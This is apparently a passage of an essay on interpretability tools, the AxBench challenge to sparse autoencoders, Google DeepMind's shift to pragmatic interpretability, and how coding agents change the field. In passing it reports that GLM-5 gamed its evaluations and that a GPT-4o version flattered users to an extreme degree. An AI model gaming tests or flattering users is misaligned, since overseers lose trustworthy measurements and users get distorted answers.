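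The effects of funding are just as hard to separate from those of tools. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, supports Neuronpedia and helped pay for AxBench, a test whose results cast doubt on the features Neuronpedia displays.

### Trigger, amplifier or by-product?

| Year | Interpretability papers at the five conferences | New shared tools | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | No figure | TransformerLens | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
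| 2023 | 13 | Pythia, Neuronpedia | 944 language-model papers |
| 2024 | 27 | Gemma Scope | First workshop; MATS scholar co-founds Decode Research |
| 2025 | 100 | circuit-tracer, Gemma Scope 2 | 3,720 language-model papers; second workshop |

TransformerLens came out before nearly all the growth in these counts, so it could have been a trigger. It let researchers test ideas quickly and, as Sawant and Krejčí note, without large amounts of computing equipment. But ChatGPT appeared in the same year, so the dates can't show which mattered more. GPT-2's weights had been public since 2019, which suggests an open model alone was not enough.

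Anthropic released circuit-tracer on 29 May 2025, after all five conferences had closed their submissions for the year, so it can't explain the jump to 100 papers. Gemma Scope 2 came out even later, so it can't explain the jump either. The first Gemma Scope came out in August 2024, about two to nine months before the deadlines, so it could have contributed.

Some of the tools were partly by-products of research and training. TransformerLens and circuit-tracer grew out of interpretability research at Anthropic, and Decode Research grew partly out of a training programme. The tools then helped more people start in the field, so "amplifier" best describes their overall effect. It is also the hardest of the three descriptions to disprove, because almost any useful tool that appears during a boom will look like an amplifier.

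None of these counts isolates a tool's effect, and Khanbayov and Kurban don't study causes. A comparison like the one economists made for research mice might do better. Gemma Scope gave Gemma 2 free dictionaries when many similar models got none, but it came out only a few weeks after Gemma 2, so there is almost no earlier research on the model to compare against. TransformerLens 3.0 looks more promising. It roughly doubled the number of supported model families in April 2026, so someone could check whether research on the newly supported families then rose faster than research on the others.

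### AxBench and the case against sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders attracted attention before most researchers could download one for a large model. Several groups published results with them in 2023, and in 2024 Anthropic reported features for concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models. Gemma Scope followed within months. Its shared dictionaries did not start the interest in sparse autoencoders, but they made features much easier to study and so let many more people work on them.

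Five months after Gemma Scope came out, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested how useful its features were. They took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels and set two tasks on Gemma 2 2B and 9B:

- In the detection task, a method had to tell texts that contained a concept from texts that did not. The score is the chance that it ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.
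- In the steering task, a method had to make the model bring in a concept, such as baseball, while it answered an ordinary instruction. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently.

The overall steering score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, so a low mark pulls it down more than it would an ordinary average. Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5. If any mark is zero, the score is zero, so a fluent and helpful answer that never mentions baseball scores zero.

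| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen from examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |

Difference in means is one of the simplest such methods. Researchers average the activations for texts with the concept, do the same for texts without it, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction they can use like a feature's direction. The method needs labelled examples, but a language model can write them for less than a cent per concept.

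The detection scores suggest that wrong or vague labels caused much of the trouble. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to pick the best feature for each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words did almost as well, so detection was an easy test. Choosing features this way also did not improve steering.

Wu and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task, though they accepted that poor labels partly explained the result. They were also promoting a rival method of their own, which scored 0.543 on steering. Like difference in means, their method works only for concepts that someone has already thought of, whereas a sparse autoencoder can also find patterns that nobody was looking for, a use that AxBench did not test.

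### Google DeepMind changes course

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the Google DeepMind team that built Gemma Scope, reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts not in the training examples. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on activations. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority "for the moment".

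Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on several other tasks, such as finding faulty data and spotting misleading patterns that a classifier had learned, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. The autoencoders looked promising at first, but simple methods gave similar results. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warns that an autoencoder can get better at reconstructing activations without becoming more useful. The study does not rule out success on other tasks, and it is not fully independent of Google DeepMind's, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

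By December 2025 the team had changed its aims more broadly. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a move from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on problems whose solution would directly make AI safer. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for such problems. It also advises researchers to try simple methods such as prompting and probing first, and to design something new only when those have failed. In a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave the example of Anthropic's research on evaluation awareness (a model's ability to recognise a test), where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

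Lower priority did not mean abandonment. The same company released the much larger Gemma Scope 2 in the month it announced its new direction.

### The 2026 reply

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that AxBench had judged sparse autoencoders by bad labels. They replaced the labels with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic. For each tag, they looked for the feature that was active in most posts with that tag and few without it. They dropped rare tags, along with features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches.

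They ran the steering test again with Gemma 2 9B and dictionaries from Gemma Scope. For several of the sites, their features scored far better than those in the original test and about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but prompting still did better.

The full title of their paper says that sparse autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines". That is fair for difference in means but not for prompting, the simplest baseline. The comparison with LoRA is also doubtful, because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, where the concepts were different and often more obscure. Prompting clearly improved with the simpler Stack Exchange tags, so LoRA might have improved too if they had rerun it. They also kept only the 50 best matches, whereas AxBench used a broad sample of labels.

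The reply does show that some features have the effects their labels describe, and that Neuronpedia's labels made the method look worse than it was. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering a model with features as controlled damage and don't recommend it for products. They see it mainly as a way to check whether a label is right.

The two sides therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Prompting is better than using sparse autoencoders to make a model talk about a chosen topic, such as baseball, and training a simple probe is probably better for detecting a known concept. Sparse autoencoders remain more useful for finding unexpected patterns, but researchers have the fewest agreed tests for that use.

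### Did the tools decide what people studied?

Shared tools clearly influenced which models researchers chose. Wu and colleagues preferred models that already had sparse autoencoders, so that they wouldn't have to train new ones. Gemma 2 27B had autoencoders too, but nobody had published a list of concepts for them, so the largest model in the test had 9 billion weights. Jørgensen and Hansen later reused the 9B model, which let them compare their scores with the earlier ones.

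The tools' influence on research questions is harder to show. Once millions of labelled features were freely available, it was easy to start a project testing what they could do, and AxBench and the reply are both projects of this kind. But easy access also helped critics, since a university group could test Google DeepMind's dictionaries within months. If the company had kept them private, outsiders would have had to take its word for how well they worked. Researchers also changed direction much faster than one would expect if an early lead had locked them in.

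Something similar may be starting with natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into ordinary sentences. One model writes a description of the activation, and a second tries to recover the activation from the description. Neuronpedia offers them for a Gemma and a Llama model. Lin and Chanin (2026) warn in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that the descriptions can be wrong or invented, and ask for volunteers to build reliable tests that are hard to game. As with sparse autoencoders, many people can use the tool before anyone has agreed on how to judge it. The same post announces new sparse autoencoders for several Qwen models and Olmo 3 32B, so people are still sharing the older tool.

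### Small models and toy problems

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) complains that researchers too often choose toy problems to show off a method and hope that someone else will apply it to something important. Potts, who also worked on AxBench, cites a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users to an extreme degree. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without using findings about its circuits or features. Potts still couldn't name a case in which interpretability had clearly made AI safer, though research on induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated patterns, had helped researchers design better models.

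Small models remain common. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026), Ladner and Althoff tested ready-made dictionaries on five models, the largest being Gemma 2 2B. They changed the wording of a sentence and compared its 20 most active features before and after. The overlap score is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists of 20 that share 15 features score 15/25 = 0.6.

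When one word was replaced with a synonym, the features that GPT-2's sparse autoencoder found before and after the edit had an average overlap of only 0.37, compared with 0.78 for Gemma 2 2B's. A researcher who tested only GPT-2, an older, widely used model, would have thought features far more fragile than they are in Gemma. The choice of dictionary also mattered, since GPT-2's transcoder scored 0.79. GPT-2 changed its predicted next word after 21 per cent of these edits, so some of its features may have changed because the model's behaviour did.

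Ladner and Althoff used small models because they wanted to prove limits on how much a dictionary can differ from the model it describes, and the software for such proofs can't yet handle a whole language model, even a small one. The best defence of convenient models and tasks is that researchers can check a method more thoroughly on them.

Artificial data allow even stricter checks, because the researcher knows the right answer. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2026) reports that three of four leading autoencoder designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of the planted features, although they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. In a real model, the same autoencoders would have seemed fairly successful, because nobody has a list of the true features to compare with. Lin and colleagues describe SynthSAEBench, a shared test of this kind with about 16,000 artificial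 features.

The complaint and the defence are both reasonable because they concern different uses. Small models and artificial datasets are good for showing that a method fails, but a method that works on them may still fail on a large model. Some behaviour also appears only in large models, as when GLM-5 gamed its evaluations and smaller models did not. Researchers who test a method only on small models therefore learn little about current AI.

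### What happens when AI can write the tools?

In April 2026, Lin and colleagues put the cost of a new tool at a few dollars. Such work had taken Nanda and other programmers months or years. A coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs programs, can now write hooks for an unfamiliar model on request, so researchers have less need of a shared library just to save typing.

An AI agent can write code to train a sparse autoencoder, but training it or running a very large model still costs money. Trained dictionaries and shared servers should therefore keep their value longer than code libraries.

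Code that is easy to produce also creates new problems. If a popular library has a mistake, one of its many users will probably notice it, but a script that an agent wrote for one project may have only one user, who may never read it. Separate scripts also give little protection against shared mistakes if agents build them all on the same few libraries.

Agents could make replication much easier. Zach Goldfine, who was still learning interpretability through an online course, built a set of scripts called MechInterp-Replication. A user names a paper and a model, and a coding agent repeats the experiment and submits its results in a standard form. Goldfine's first draft repeated an Anthropic study of emotion concepts on six open-weight models with 1 to 9 billion weights, which few people would have done by hand. Lin and colleagues plan to list such replications in their public directory and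 want to compare them with more careful ones done by people. Until someone makes that comparison, a failed replication could mean that the original finding was wrong or that the agent made a mistake.

Common tests also become easier to exploit when AI agents can try many designs. David Chanin, who maintains SAELens, had Claude work on its own to improve sparse autoencoders on SynthSAEBench. If an agent tries 100 equally good designs, and chance typically shifts each score by about one point, the best score will beat the average by about 2.5 points through luck alone. A person who tried five designs would gain only about 1.2 points. A benchmark that agents use heavily therefore needs hidden test data.

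Coding agents seem to make shared code less important and shared standards more important, especially the agreed measures that the field still lacks. People also have to check what the agents produce. Some of the submissions behind the 2026 workshop's rapid growth looked like careless AI output, and Lin and Chanin now ask contributors to use AI "as a copilot, not the director".
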